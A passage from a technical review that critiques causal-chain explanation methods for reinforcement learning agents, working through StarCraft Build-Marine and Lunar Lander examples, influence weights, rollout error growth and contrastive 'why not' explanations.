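In StarCraft nobody has a complete list of the true links to compare with the result. Yu and colleagues therefore built an artificial environment whose equations they had written themselves, the one with the misleading variables $x_1$ and $\tau$ from the previous section. It has five state variables and four actions, numbered 0 to 3. The equation for $x_3$ shows how the parents change with the action:

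$$x_3' = x_3 + \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } a = 0 \\ x_2 & \text{if } a = 1 \\ 5 & \text{if } a = 2 \\ 10 & \text{if } a = 3 \end{cases} \; + \text{noise}$$

| Action | Parents of the next $x_3$ among the state variables |
|---|---|
| 0 | $x_3$, $x_1$ |
| 1 | $x_3$, $x_2$ |
| 2 | $x_3$ |
| 3 | $x_3$ |

A single graph would give $x_3$ all three parents under every action. The other equations are simpler. Apart from noise, the next $x_2$ equals the current $x_1$ under action 0 and the current $x_2$ otherwise. The next $x_4$ is mostly the current $x_4$, plus a tenth of $x_3$. $x_1$ depends only on its previous value, and $\tau$ depends only on its previous value and the action.

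Yu and colleagues compared three ways of recovering these links. Learning a separate graph for each action was 97.0% accurate, and using attention alone, with every input connected to every output, was 90.0% accurate. The full method, which discovers one graph and then applies attention, was 99.3% accurate. They conclude that the discovered graph removes most of the false links and that attention alone isn't enough. They regard separate graphs as sound in theory but inefficient with data, so that approach might match the full method if it had more records.

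With five inputs, five outputs and four actions, there are 100 possible links between state variables, of which only 26 exist. Guessing that each variable depends on its own previous value and on no other state variable would get 92 right. If the published accuracy counts all 100, attention alone did worse than this guess, at 90.0%. Separate graphs made about three mistakes on average, and the full method made fewer than one.

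The test also suits the method because, in all five equations, the parents depend only on the action and never on the state. In StarCraft, the state also affects how much a variable matters. The number of depots matters a great deal to an agent that has none and wants to build a barracks, but hardly at all to one that has seven.

### Game time as the cause of supply depots

When Yu and colleagues used attention alone in Build-Marine, they got the false arrow from game time to depots described in the previous section. Game time had an influence weight of about 0.78 under "build a depot". They write that the chain would suggest that building depots brings their number to 4 because the game time is 140. Game time was also a main parent of money under "build a barracks", since money usually accumulates as the game goes on.

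A higher cut-off would not have helped, because any cut-off high enough to remove game time would also have removed every other parent. The weights add up to 1, and game time had about 0.78, leaving only about 0.22 for the current depots, the money, the other variables and the action combined.

Game time can get such a high weight because the training objective measures only how well the network predicts. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) argues more generally that a network with ordinary attention can use any input whose weight isn't zero, so the true cause won't necessarily get the highest weight. A cut-off can then keep false links and remove real ones.

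The discovered graph removes game time as a candidate for explaining the depots, but it only limits which variables can receive a weight. The network still sets the weights of the remaining parents by the same objective, so the argument applies to them too.

### How to read an influence weight

Yu and colleagues interpret the weight $\alpha_i^j$ as a measure of how much output $j$ depends on variable $i$ under the given action, but this interpretation has two problems.

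The weights don't depend on the current state. The query comes from the action alone, and the keys are fixed after training, so the depots get the same weight in predicting the next number of barracks whether the agent has none or seven. The forecast can still differ between these cases because the contribution vectors depend on the values of the variables, but only the weights determine which arrows appear in the chain.

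This affects the paper's main example, in which Yu and colleagues say that the agent built depots to gain permission to build barracks and to provide supplies for marines. The agent already had seven depots and one barracks. A single depot is enough for permission, so building more could not have helped to get it. The arrow from depots to barracks describes a real rule of the game, but that rule made no difference in this state. The second reason may well be right, since depots raise the limit on army size.

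The other problem is that a weight isn't an effect size. The decoder receives the weight multiplied by the contribution vector, and training doesn't force these vectors to have similar scales. Take the weights of 0.79 for depots and 0.11 for money again, and suppose that one extra depot shifts its contribution vector by 1 unit, while a typical change in money shifts its vector by 10. The shifts in $h$ are then 0.79 for the depot and 1.1 for the money, so money has the larger influence on $h$ even though a cut-off of 0.2 on the weights would remove it.

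Influence weights are also always positive, so they can't show whether a parent raises or lowers the output. For example, building a depot reduces the money available for marines, but a reader can't tell from the weight on money that the effect is negative. To measure an effect, one would have to change the parent and compare the forecasts.

### Models whose arrows depend on the state

Several recent models let the graph change with the state. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example that pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked, so the arrow from "push" to "open" should exist only in some states. In their model, a network assigns each state to one of a limited number of groups, and each group has its own graph. They assume that a single graph learned from mixed data contains every parent from every group. The single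 graph for all actions in Build-Marine has the same flaw, since it keeps an arrow that matters under only one action.

For the barracks, such a model could separate states with no depots from states with at least one. The second group would have no arrow from depots to barracks, as long as the agent couldn't lose all its depots within a step.

Zhao and colleagues also check the arrows by setting a variable to a new value and observing whether the others change. In a version of the Chemical test environment with two noisy variables, their model predicted 63.2% of outcomes correctly in states unlike those in training. The single-graph methods of Wang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues reached 35.6% and 37.9%. Another model with several graphs reached 57.8%, a difference within the spread of the results. Without the checks, the accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' model fell to 48.3% in this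 version, but in another version it was slightly higher without them (50.6% against 49.8%). The results are clearer evidence for using more than one graph than for the checks.

*SPARTAN* computes the arrows separately for each state, without fixed groups. It replaces ordinary attention with hard attention, in which each link is either on or off. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026), which uses the same design, explains that the network turns each attention score into a probability and draws a 0 or a 1 from it. A 0 blocks all information along that link, and training penalises the number of open paths, which favours closing unnecessary ones. A missing arrow is then easier to interpret than a small influence weight, because an input cannot have affected the forecast if every path from it is closed. With Yu and colleagues' cut-off, by contrast, a parent can be dropped from the explanation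 even though it helped produce the forecast.

Neither of these models measures how large an effect is. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, do estimate effects, and they do so separately for each state. They fit a model $f$ that predicts the change in one variable from another variable $z$ and a set of further variables $x$. The weight of the arrow is the difference between two predictions,

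$$f(1, x) - f(0, x),$$

where $x$ keeps its current values. For numerical variables, which the program standardises, $z = 0$ means the average and $z = 1$ means one standard deviation above it. The program draws the arrow only if at least 97.5% of its estimates of this difference have the same sign. The weights can be negative, so they can represent costs.

However, Zhang and colleagues do not tie arrows to actions. They developed their method for MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research in which each player controls many units at once. They argue that an arrow between the numbers of two types of unit, for example, may reflect many simultaneous actions by both players, so it makes little sense to assign the arrow to a single action. They also object that some arrows in an action influence model are trivial, since anyone watching the game can see that units attacking the enemy's base always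 affect it.

The drawback is that the arrows reflect both the rules of the game and the agent's habits. In one game state, the estimated effect of the agent's ranged units on its heavy units is −0.88, and the effect in the other direction is −0.55. The agent's ranged units don't destroy its heavy units. Zhang and colleagues interpret the two arrows as a trade-off in what the agent produces, and they describe their models as simplified stand-ins for the policy's behaviour. Such models are useful for understanding a strategy, but someone who asks why the agent built a depot at a particular step wants to know what that one action changes.

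Like Madumal and colleagues, they measured how well the model predicts the agent's actions, which doesn't show whether the estimated effects are right. The model predicted 88.7% of actions correctly in Lunar Lander and 86.0% in a small version of MicroRTS, compared with 85.1% and 80.3% for a decision tree. The decision tree did better in Cartpole, with 94.1% against the model's 91.4%.

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a model for robots in which the graph depends on both the state and the action. One part of the network determines which arrows exist, and another gives each arrow a positive or negative strength. If a robot arm pushes a red block into a blue one, the graph has arrows from the gripper to the red block and from the red block to the blue one. If the arm grasps the red block instead, the model generates a new graph, in which the arrow between the blocks may be missing.

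The strengths in this design have the same problem of scale as influence weights, although the design appears to address all the complaints about those weights. The network multiplies each strength by a learned "message" from the sending object, so doubling the message and halving the strength would leave every forecast unchanged, as would reversing the sign of both. Yang and colleagues plan to test the model in simulation, including whether it recovers the right graph, but they report no results.

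### What the sparse graph costs in learning

In Cartpole, both versions of Lunar Lander, and Build-Marine, Yu and colleagues also tested whether a model simple enough for explanations is accurate enough to train an agent. In each round, the agent collects real data, and the program updates the causal model and then trains the policy on simulated steps. They used five copies of the model to reduce the effect of errors in any one.

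They compared this with two dense models. One was a standard neural network that takes all the inputs together, and the other was their own attention network with every possible arrow. They also trained a model-free agent.

In all four environments, the agent that learned with the causal model performed about as well as those with dense models. The comparison with the model-free agent varied:

- In Cartpole and the discrete Lunar Lander, the agents with models learned much faster.
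- In Build-Marine, they reached higher returns.
- In the continuous Lunar Lander, the returns were similar, but learning was more stable with a model.

Yu and colleagues present these results as learning curves and conclude that the drawback of the sparse graph is acceptable. The simulated sequences were short, with at most five steps in the first three tasks and ten in Build-Marine, so errors had few steps over which to build up. An explanation that follows an action over fifty steps would need a more accurate model.

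The comparison also doesn't test everything that goes into an explanation. The network uses all the discovered parents to simulate steps, while an explanation uses only those above the cut-off. For the continuous Lunar Lander, Yu and colleagues used a much stricter discovery threshold for explanations than for training, so the learning curves don't show how much performance would have dropped with the sparser graph.

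In Build-Marine, the same model was used to explain the agent and to train it, so this environment is the best test of the claim that one model can do both. The agent did about as well as agents with dense models even though the final graph lacked the arrow from workers to money, so good returns don't show that a graph is complete.

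## Following one action through time to a reward

An action influence model covers a single step. To trace an action's effect to a later reward, Yu and colleagues link several copies of the model, one per step, and choose each copy's arrows based on the agent's action at that step.

### Building the chain

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the starting state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ that needs explaining. This can be the action the agent took or an alternative.
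2. Simulate the most likely trajectory for $H$ steps. The first action is $a_t$, the policy picks the later ones, and the world model predicts the states and outcomes. If a recording of the real states and actions exists, use that instead.
3. Make a node for every state, outcome and reward variable at every step. Draw an arrow from a state variable to a next-state or outcome variable if its influence weight under that step's action exceeds the cut-off. The arrows into the rewards come from the user's formulas.
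4. At the first step, remove every arrow into a variable that the action can't affect, which means a variable with no action among its parents in the discovered graph.
5. Choose the target rewards. If the user names none, take all of them.
6. Search for all paths from the state variables at step $t$ to the target rewards. Together, these paths are the causal chain.

Step 4 excludes paths unrelated to the action. For example, if an engine's thrust changes a lander's velocity at the next step but its position only at the step after that, the lander's next position doesn't depend on the current thrust. Without step 4, the chain would still include a path from the current position through the next position to a reward for being closer to the target.

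The rule still lets some irrelevant paths through. When the agent builds a depot, the number of barracks stays the same, but the action is still a parent of that number because building a barracks instead would change it. The arrow from the current number of barracks to the number at the next step therefore stays if its weight is high enough, and a path can run from the existing barracks to the marines. Including this path makes sense if the chain should cover everything that depends on the agent's choice, since choosing a depot meant not choosing a barracks. But it would mislead someone who reads the chain as a list of things the depot changed.

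The search can also miss a direct effect of the action. The graph has no node for the action, so all paths start from state variables. If an output depended on the action alone, it would have no incoming arrow, so no path could reach it. The fuel a lander burns in one step may be such an output, since it depends on the throttles. Adding a node for the first action and starting the search there as well could fix this.

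The time and memory needed are of order

$$O(n^2 H),$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs or outputs of one step, whichever is larger. Build-Marine has seven inputs and six outputs, so $n^2 H$ is 49 × 4 = 196 for a four-step chain. Doubling the number of variables makes the chain four times as expensive, compared with eight times for discovering the graph. Yu and colleagues report that their program generated each chain almost instantly.

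The number of paths can grow much faster than this. In a graph with six variables per step and every arrow present, about $6 \times 10^{14}$ paths lead from one variable now to one variable twenty steps later. The program can avoid listing them by marking every node it can reach from the start and every node from which it can reach a target reward, then keeping the nodes with both marks. This shortcut is less helpful to a person who has to read the result. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) object to path-based explanations for this reason in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, and add that many of the paths have no clear practical meaning.

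### From supply depots to six marines

In Yu and colleagues' main example, the agent with seven depots and one barracks builds more depots. The table gives the values from their written version of the chain. A dash means they give no value.

| Time | Depots | Barracks | Marines | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 1 | 0 | 505 |
| After 1 step | 11 | 1 | 0 | 330 |
| After 2 steps | – | 3 | 0 | 465 |
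| After 3 steps | – | 6 | 0 | 430 (see below) |
| After 4 steps | – | – | 6 | – |

The six new marines bring a reward of 6 at the fourth step.

Yu and colleagues write that money "decreases from 330 to 430" in the third step, but that is an increase, and the second step ended at 465. They probably meant a decrease from 465 to 430. The price of a barracks, 150 in the standard game, supports this reading if the agent pays for each building in the step in which it appears. In the second step, it would have spent 300 on two barracks while its money rose by 135, so it would have earned 435. In the third step, it would have spent 450 on three barracks. A fall from 465 to 430 would then mean it earned 415, close to the previous step, whereas a rise from 330 to 430 would mean it earned 550.

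Several paths lead from the depots and the money to the reward:

- Depots allow the agent to build barracks in the second and third steps, and the barracks train marines in the fourth.
- The depots remain standing and raise the limit on the number of marines.
- The money left after paying for the depots limits how many barracks and marines the agent can buy.

Each arrow matches a rule of StarCraft, but the values suggest that the four new depots contributed little to these six marines. The agent was already allowed to build barracks and had plenty of room for marines. In the standard game, one depot supports eight marines or workers, so seven depots support 56, and the main base supports some more. The limit would have mattered only if the agent had at least fifty workers, and this agent had hardly explored building workers.

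The benefit of the depots therefore probably came later, once the army had outgrown the old limit, and a four-step chain can't show that. The six marines might have appeared without the new depots, perhaps even sooner, because the agent could have spent the money on barracks instead. A path in the graph shows how the depots could affect the reward. Finding out whether they did would require comparing this future with one in which the agent did something else.

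The chain also doesn't explain the agent's income. Money rose in the second step even though the agent was buying barracks, so the workers must have brought in more than the barracks cost. But the learned graph has no arrow from workers to money, so the chain can trace most of the new money only to the old money.

### A thrust in Lunar Lander

Yu and colleagues fitted the model for the continuous Lunar Lander to 150,000 samples from an already trained policy. A chain with every kind of reward would be hard to read, so they chose two, one for getting closer to the landing site and one for reducing the craft's tilt.

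The resulting chain also covers four steps. The engine thrust first changes the horizontal, vertical and angular velocities. These velocities then change the position and the angle, which determine the two rewards.

A simplified equation of motion shows why this takes more than one step. Let $x$ be the horizontal position, $v$ the horizontal velocity and $u$ the change in velocity that the thrust produces:

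$$v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t.$$

A thrust at step $t$ changes the velocity at $t+1$ but not the position. If the later thrusts stay the same, the position changes by $u$ at $t+2$, by $2u$ at $t+3$ and by $3u$ at $t+4$. A one-step chain would show no effect on the distance, although the effect keeps growing as long as nothing counteracts it.

Yu and colleagues write that the action "reduces (or increases)" the angle and the distance. They can't say which, because the arrows don't show whether an effect is positive or negative. The simulated values don't show this either. A lander already moving towards the site gets closer even while its engine slows it down, so a falling distance doesn't show that the thrust helped.

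The chain also doesn't distinguish the main and lateral engines, because neither throttle has a node in the extended graph. To find out which engine turned the craft, a user would have to go back to the discovered one-step graph, where each throttle has its own arrows.

### One future out of many

The simulation follows only the most likely trajectory, which may still be unlikely. If the most likely outcome has a 90% chance at each of ten steps, independently of the others, the whole trajectory has only about a 35% chance. In the remaining cases, the agent may reach a different state and take a different action, which would give the chain different arrows.

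This matters most for precautions. Suppose a lander fires its engine to lower the risk of a crash from 5% to 1%. The most likely trajectory contains no crash whether or not the engine fires. The chain would show the thrust changing the craft's speed and position, but not the crash that the thrust was meant to prevent.

Predicting averages can also lead the simulation into states that can't occur in the game. For a numerical variable, the most likely value is the mean of the predicted distribution. If an attempt to build a barracks failed half the time, the correct mean would be half a barracks, and the simulation would continue from there.

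One could simulate many futures and report how often each path appears. Simulating a thousand futures takes a thousand times as much computation as simulating one, which is practical when each simulation takes almost no time. Many simulations are still needed even with a recording of what really happened, because the recording also contains only one future, which may reflect good or bad luck. There is no recording for an action that the agent didn't take.

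### How errors add up along the chain

A long chain can fail because one of its arrows is wrong. In their artificial test environment, Yu and colleagues recovered 99.3% of the links correctly. If a chain has ten links and each is right with probability 0.993, independently of the others, then all ten are right with probability

$$0.993^{10} \approx 0.93.$$

With the 90.0% accuracy of attention alone, the figure would be 35%.

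The real figure could be lower than 93%, because the published accuracy also counts links that the program correctly left out, whereas a chain contains only links that it drew. If, as before, the accuracy refers to all 100 possible links, of which 26 exist, the program made 0.7 mistakes on average. If all of these were false links, it drew 26.7 links and 97.4% of them were right, so all ten links in a chain would be right about 77% of the time.

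The links in a chain aren't independent, because the same learned arrow can appear at many steps. If the arrow from game time to depots is false, it is false every time the agent builds a depot. A chain that used a single learned link ten times would be entirely right with probability 0.993, but if that link were wrong, all ten steps would be wrong. Using recorded data doesn't fix this, because the arrows still come from the model.

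Simulated chains also contain errors in the values. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so a small mistake can grow. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error. The error $e_k$ after $k$ steps then satisfies

$$e_{k+1} \leq L e_k + \epsilon, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad e_H \leq \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

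if the simulation starts from the true state and $L$ isn't 1. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives essentially the same rate of growth. With $L = 1.2$, the bound is 5.4 times the one-step error after four steps, 26 times after ten and 187 times after twenty. With $L = 0.8$, old errors shrink and the total never exceeds five times the one-step error.

A world model's accuracy over a few steps doesn't show how long a chain can safely be. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several world models. One of them, MoSim, had a relatively low error at first, but its error grew exponentially as the simulation got longer. The errors of the other three models changed less. In a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

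A wrong value in a causal chain can also lead to wrong arrows. Suppose a barracks costs 150 units of money, and the model predicts that the agent will have 140 when it would really have 160. The simulated agent may wait or build something cheaper, while the real agent would build a barracks. The program would then draw the arrows for the wrong action, and later predictions would start from a state with too few barracks.

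Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, analyse a similar feedback. Their models predict both the values at the nodes of a graph and the links between the nodes, which stand for things like tools that depend on one another. Let $L_X$ be the growth factor for errors in the values and $M_A$ the one for errors in the links. $L_A$ measures how strongly link errors affect the next values, and $M_X$ how strongly value errors affect the next links. The errors can then grow together by a factor of up to about

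$$\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(L_X + M_A) + \sqrt{(L_X - M_A)^2 + 4 L_A M_X}\,\right]$$

per step over a long simulation. If $L_X$ and $M_A$ are both 1, neither kind of error grows by itself, apart from the new errors that each step adds. If $L_A$ and $M_X$ are both 0.2, the combined factor is 1.2.

These bounds describe the worst case, and Song and Cai's experiments show that actual errors can be much smaller. For five of the six models they tested, the median error was lower after 48 steps than after one, although they write that error increases with the length of the simulation. The shape of the graph didn't predict the final error well either. In graphs where every node connects to every other, the estimated factor for the growth of errors was 225, compared with 8.7 for nodes in a row, yet the median error after 32 steps was lower (0.00017 against 0.0005). Someone who wants to know how reliable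 a ten-step chain is should therefore measure the model's error over ten steps in the task at hand.

### Effects through the agent's own later choices

The extended graph contains states, outcomes and rewards but no later actions. Those actions determine which arrows exist at each step, but no arrow leads from a state to the action the agent takes because of it. The graph therefore omits any effect that occurs through a change in the agent's later actions.

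Suppose the policy in Build-Marine is to build barracks only once the agent has at least ten depots. If an agent with seven depots builds four more, it will build barracks at the next step, whereas if it had done nothing, it would still be building depots. The new depots cause the new barracks by changing what the agent chooses. The graph's arrow from depots to barracks, however, represents the game's rule that barracks require a depot. Without that rule, the arrow would be missing and the chain would leave out the effect, even though the depots would influence the agent's choice just as much.

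The effects an action has through later actions can be large. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Triantafyllou and colleagues attributed 45.6% of the effect of changing one treatment decision to the later decisions of the clinician and an AI assistant. Madumal and colleagues found that people also tend to mention later actions when they explain an agent's play. An explanation such as "It built depots so that it could go on to build barracks" describes a plan, which a graph without later actions can't represent.

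The obvious remedy, adding a node for each later action, would make the chain about as hard to read as the dense models that Yu and colleagues rejected. Each node would need arrows from the state variables that influence the choice and arrows to the variables that the action changes. The policy is usually a dense neural network that receives every state variable, so all six variables would have arrows into each action, and the action would have arrows to almost all variables at the next step. Nearly everything would be connected to everything else within one step.

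A sparse set of arrows into the action would avoid this. Zhang and colleagues learn such arrows from recorded play. Their program tests the arrows by predicting the action from each parent separately and combining the predictions, giving more weight to parents with stronger arrows. They use the arrows to predict the action in a single state, so how well they would work in a chain over many steps is still unknown.

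### Choosing the horizon and the rewards

The number of steps $H$ has to be large enough for the chain to include the effect. In the simplified Build-Marine game, an agent without depots needs three steps to get its first marine, one each for the depot, the barracks and the marine. With $H = 2$, the chain could include the money spent on the depot but not the marines that the barracks would later train. Short chains generally make investments look worse than they are, since the costs come first.

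The discount factor gives a rough idea of how much of the future a chain leaves out. If the agent received the same reward at every step, the share of the discounted return that falls within the first $H$ steps would be

$$1 - \gamma^H.$$

With the discount factor of 0.97 that Yu and colleagues used for Build-Marine, four steps cover about 11% of the return. It takes 23 steps to cover half and 76 to cover 90%. For Lunar Lander, with a factor of 0.975, four steps cover about 10%. The agent builds more marines later in the game, once it has more barracks, so four steps early in Build-Marine probably cover less than 11%. The published chains illustrate the method well, but they are too short to show most of the return the agent was trained to maximize.

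The world model's reliability limits how far an action can be followed through time. Successful training on simulations of at most ten steps, as in Build-Marine, is not evidence that the model works over 76 steps. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the growth of errors and concludes that none of them eliminates it.

A program can stop simulating when its model becomes too uncertain, instead of fixing $H$ in advance. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) separates uncertainty due to chance in the environment from uncertainty due to a lack of data. It sets one limit on the information lost to model error in a single step and another on the total lost along the path. This separation is useful for causal chains because uncertainty from chance calls for more simulated futures, while a lack of data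 is a reason to end the chain.

The method in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) records how uncertain the model is at a chosen number of steps near the end of a warm-up phase. It then uses that level as a limit and stops any later simulation that reaches it, but never before a minimum length.

These rules come from research on training agents and need care when used for explanations. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several copies of the model and measure how much they disagree. Yu and colleagues train five copies, but *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100, on the grounds that five are too few for long simulations. Copies that share the same causal graph also share its gaps, so all five could agree on a forecast of money that ignores the workers, and the program would not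 stop.

A longer horizon doesn't help if no variable carries the effect from one step to the next. Suppose a barracks took three steps to build and the state counted only finished barracks. Ordering one would reduce the money at once, but nothing in the state would show that a barracks was being built. A graph whose arrows connect only successive steps would then have no path from the order to the finished barracks, however large $H$ was. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes D3HRL, a method that searches several past steps for causes. Arrows that skip steps could provide the missing path, but would require testing more possible links. Adding the number of unfinished barracks to the state would be simpler if the game supplies it.

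The choice of target rewards depends on the question. Explaining how a thrust affected the landing angle requires only the reward for the angle, but explaining why the thrust was worthwhile requires every reward it could affect, including the penalties. The two rewards that Yu and colleagues chose for the lander leave out fuel, so their chain can't show the penalty for the fuel the thrust used. If a chain with all the rewards is too crowded, one can draw a separate chain for each reward.

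It is safest to choose the rewards before looking at the simulated future. Otherwise it is easy to pick the ones that happened to go up, which makes almost any action seem to have had a good reason.

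## Turning the chain into an answer to "why" and "why not"

Even a short causal chain is a lot to read, so someone has to decide what to leave out. Four steps of Build-Marine involve five states with six variables each, or 30 values, plus the rewards. The 76 steps needed to cover 90% of the discounted return would involve 462 values. A few of these, such as the game time, aren't on any path to a reward, but most could be. In larger environments, even drawing the graph is hard. Zhang and colleagues write that displaying hundreds of variables remains a challenge for using CausalXRL in industry.

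### The complete and the minimally complete explanation

Madumal and colleagues treat an explanation as a pair. One half is the event to explain, here an action, and the other is the set of causes offered for it. Yu and colleagues adapt this to chains that run through time, and write the causes as

$$(x_r, x_h, x_i).$$

$x_r$ contains the reward variables in the chain, $x_h$ the state variables at the step when the agent acts, and $x_i$ variables in between. A *complete explanation* includes all of these in-between variables in $x_i$, while a *minimally complete explanation* includes only the parents of the rewards. A program then inserts the variable names and values into a sentence template.

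Madumal and colleagues chose these parts because psychological research suggests that the goal matters most when people explain an action. An agent's rewards serve as its goals, but a reward is only a number. The variables that directly produce it, such as the number of marines, show what the agent is trying to achieve. The variables at the start of the chain give the immediate reason for the action.

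For the agent that built depots, Yu and colleagues' two answers come to this:

| | Complete | Minimally complete |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | More depots, less money | – |
| After 2 steps | More barracks, more money | – |
| After 3 steps | More barracks again, another change in money | – |
| After 4 steps | Six marines | Six marines |
| Result | A reward of 6 | A reward of 6 |

By the definition, the short answer should also mention the starting depots and money, but Yu and colleagues leave them out. They write only that building depots will eventually bring six marines and a reward of 6. Anyone puzzled by the depots will still be puzzled, because the sentence omits the barracks that connect them to the marines. The same explanation would fit any other action followed by six marines.

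The rule suits the graph that Madumal and colleagues wrote it for, which has one node per variable. In that graph, the chain for building a depot runs from depots to army size and then to two rewards, for destroying enemy units and buildings. This chain has nothing in the middle to drop, so the complete and short explanations are the same. If a chain instead has a copy of every variable at every step, its middle grows with each step, but the short explanation hardly gets longer.

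The complete answer begins by saying that building depots causes all the listed changes, including the rise in money during the second step, which the depots didn't cause. Money is in the chain only because it lies on a path to the reward. A more careful template would say that the agent's money rose and that it limited how many barracks the agent could buy.

### Comparing two futures

Often the person asking has an alternative in mind. A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why this action and not that one" with the differences between two chains. Yu and colleagues define it as follows:

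1. Take the trajectory that followed the agent's real action, build its chain and shorten it to the minimally complete explanation $x$.
2. Go back to the same state, replace the action with the rejected one, and let the world model and the policy simulate the next $H$ steps.
3. Build the chain for this second trajectory and shorten it to $y$.
4. Keep the variables that appear in only one of the two explanations or have different values in them, together with the rewards from the real chain.

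The part kept from the real chain is

$$x^{\text{diff}} = \{\, v \in x : v \notin y \ \text{ or } \ x(v) \neq y(v) \,\},$$

and $y^{\text{diff}}$ has the same form with $x$ and $y$ exchanged.

This example uses the simplified game with invented numbers. An agent has 500 units of money and no income, depots, barracks or marines. A depot costs 100, a barracks 150 and a marine 50. The policy builds a depot if there is none, then a barracks if there is none, and then marines. The agent builds a depot, and someone asks why it didn't build a barracks.

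| | Agent builds a depot | Agent tries to build a barracks |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 1 depot, 400 money | Nothing built, 500 money |
| After 2 steps | 1 depot, 1 barracks, 250 money | 1 depot, 400 money |
| After 3 steps | 1 depot, 1 barracks, 1 marine, 200 money | 1 depot, 1 barracks, 250 money |
| Total reward | 1 | 0 |

In the second future, the first attempt fails because there is no depot, and the policy then builds in the right order. Both futures begin in the same state, so the starting variables cancel out unless only one of the chains includes them. The remaining difference is that the first future produces one marine and the second produces none. The answer would be that the agent built a depot because this gets it a marine within three steps, and it would have had none by then if it had tried to build a barracks.

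That's true, but it omits the actual reason, which is that a barracks requires a depot. The procedure shortens the chains before comparing them, which removes the variables that would have shown this. Comparing the complete chains first would show that the futures differ in the number of depots after one step and in the number of barracks after two. Including those two differences would make the answer only a few words longer.

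The example also shows how little a single action may change. One step later, the agent has two marines in the first future and one in the second, so the failed attempt has only delayed everything by a step. After the first action, the agent follows its usual policy and soon makes up for the delay. Explaining why the agent doesn't follow a different strategy would require a comparison with a different policy.

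The comparison can also favour the alternative action. For instance, the agent with seven depots might have got its marines sooner by building barracks straight away. A template that begins with "because" would then present a disadvantage as a reason. It would be better to report that the model predicts no advantage for the agent's action over four steps. This may be because the horizon is too short, the model is wrong, or the agent made a poor choice.

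The definition is also biased, because the first trajectory is what really happened and the second always comes from the model. If the model generally predicts too few marines, every rejected action will look worse than the one the agent took. Simulating both trajectories with the same model would largely remove this bias.

### When would the agent have built a barracks?

Madumal and colleagues answer "why not" by looking for the conditions under which the agent would have chosen the rejected action, whereas Yu and colleagues ask what would have followed from it. In Madumal and colleagues' example, an agent with 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and an army of 22 builds a depot, and the user asks why it didn't build a barracks. The program uses the learned equations to work out a state in which the agent would have built a barracks. That state has 3 depots, so the explanation contrasts the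 agent's 1 depot with the 3 in that state.

The sentence shown to the user leaves out both numbers. It says that building a depot is more desirable in order to have more depots, as the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. With the numbers, the user would learn that the agent tends to move on to barracks once it has about three depots, and could better predict what it will do next. Madumal and colleagues call these numbers the optimal conditions, but the learned equation for depots reflects what the agent usually does, so three may just be its usual number of depots at that stage.

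### Adding the agent's choice to the chain

A causal chain through the environment shows why an action would be good, but not why the agent chose it. The chain for building a depot would be the same if the agent had chosen that action at random. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the reason for adding a *surrogate policy*, a simple, readable model trained to imitate the agent's policy.

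The surrogate is a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. During the agent's training, the program records each state and the action taken in it, and the tree learns to predict the action from the state. To keep explanations short, the tree may have only as many end points, or leaves, as there are actions. This table compares how often the small tree, a tree of unlimited size and the best of the earlier regression equations predicted the agent's action correctly, in percent:

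| Task | Best equations | Small tree | Unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| Mountain Car | 69.7 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Taxi | 74.2 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 97.4 | 86.0 |

The small tree does almost as well as the unlimited one overall, and much better in StarCraft II. But if each action has a single leaf, only one path leads to it. An agent might build depots early to unlock barracks and later to raise the limit on its army, and the tree would give the same reason both times. About 27% of the time in Lunar Lander, the tree's path also leads to an action that the agent didn't take.

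To explain an action, the program follows the tree's path for the current state and notes which variables it tests. It then keeps only those that also lie in the middle of the action's causal chain:

$$N = X_a \cap X_d,$$

where $X_d$ contains the variables from the tree and $X_a$ the intermediate variables of the chain. In the StarCraft example, the tree chooses a depot after testing the size of the army, which is 4, and the number of barracks, which is 1. The chain for a depot contains the army but not the barracks. The answer is therefore that the agent built a depot because its army has 4 units and its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. (The running text of the paper names the barracks as the shared variable, but the printed answer uses the army, which also fits the chain.)

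The intersection removes variables that the paper treats as causally irrelevant to the action, which is odd if the aim is to explain the choice. A variable can be a reason for choosing an action without being one of its effects. For example, the number of barracks isn't downstream of the depot in the hand-drawn graph, but the tree tested it before choosing a depot, which is some evidence that it influenced the agent.

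To answer a "why not" question, the program looks for a small change that would make the tree choose the other action. It starts with the test nearest the leaf and moves that variable 0.01 past its threshold. In one example, the agent has 3 barracks, and the path requires more than 2. The program changes the number to 1.99, which makes the tree choose to build a barracks, and the explanation contrasts 3 with 1.99. Barracks come in whole numbers, so a readable answer would say that the agent would have built another one if it had two or fewer.

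### Actions that make other actions possible

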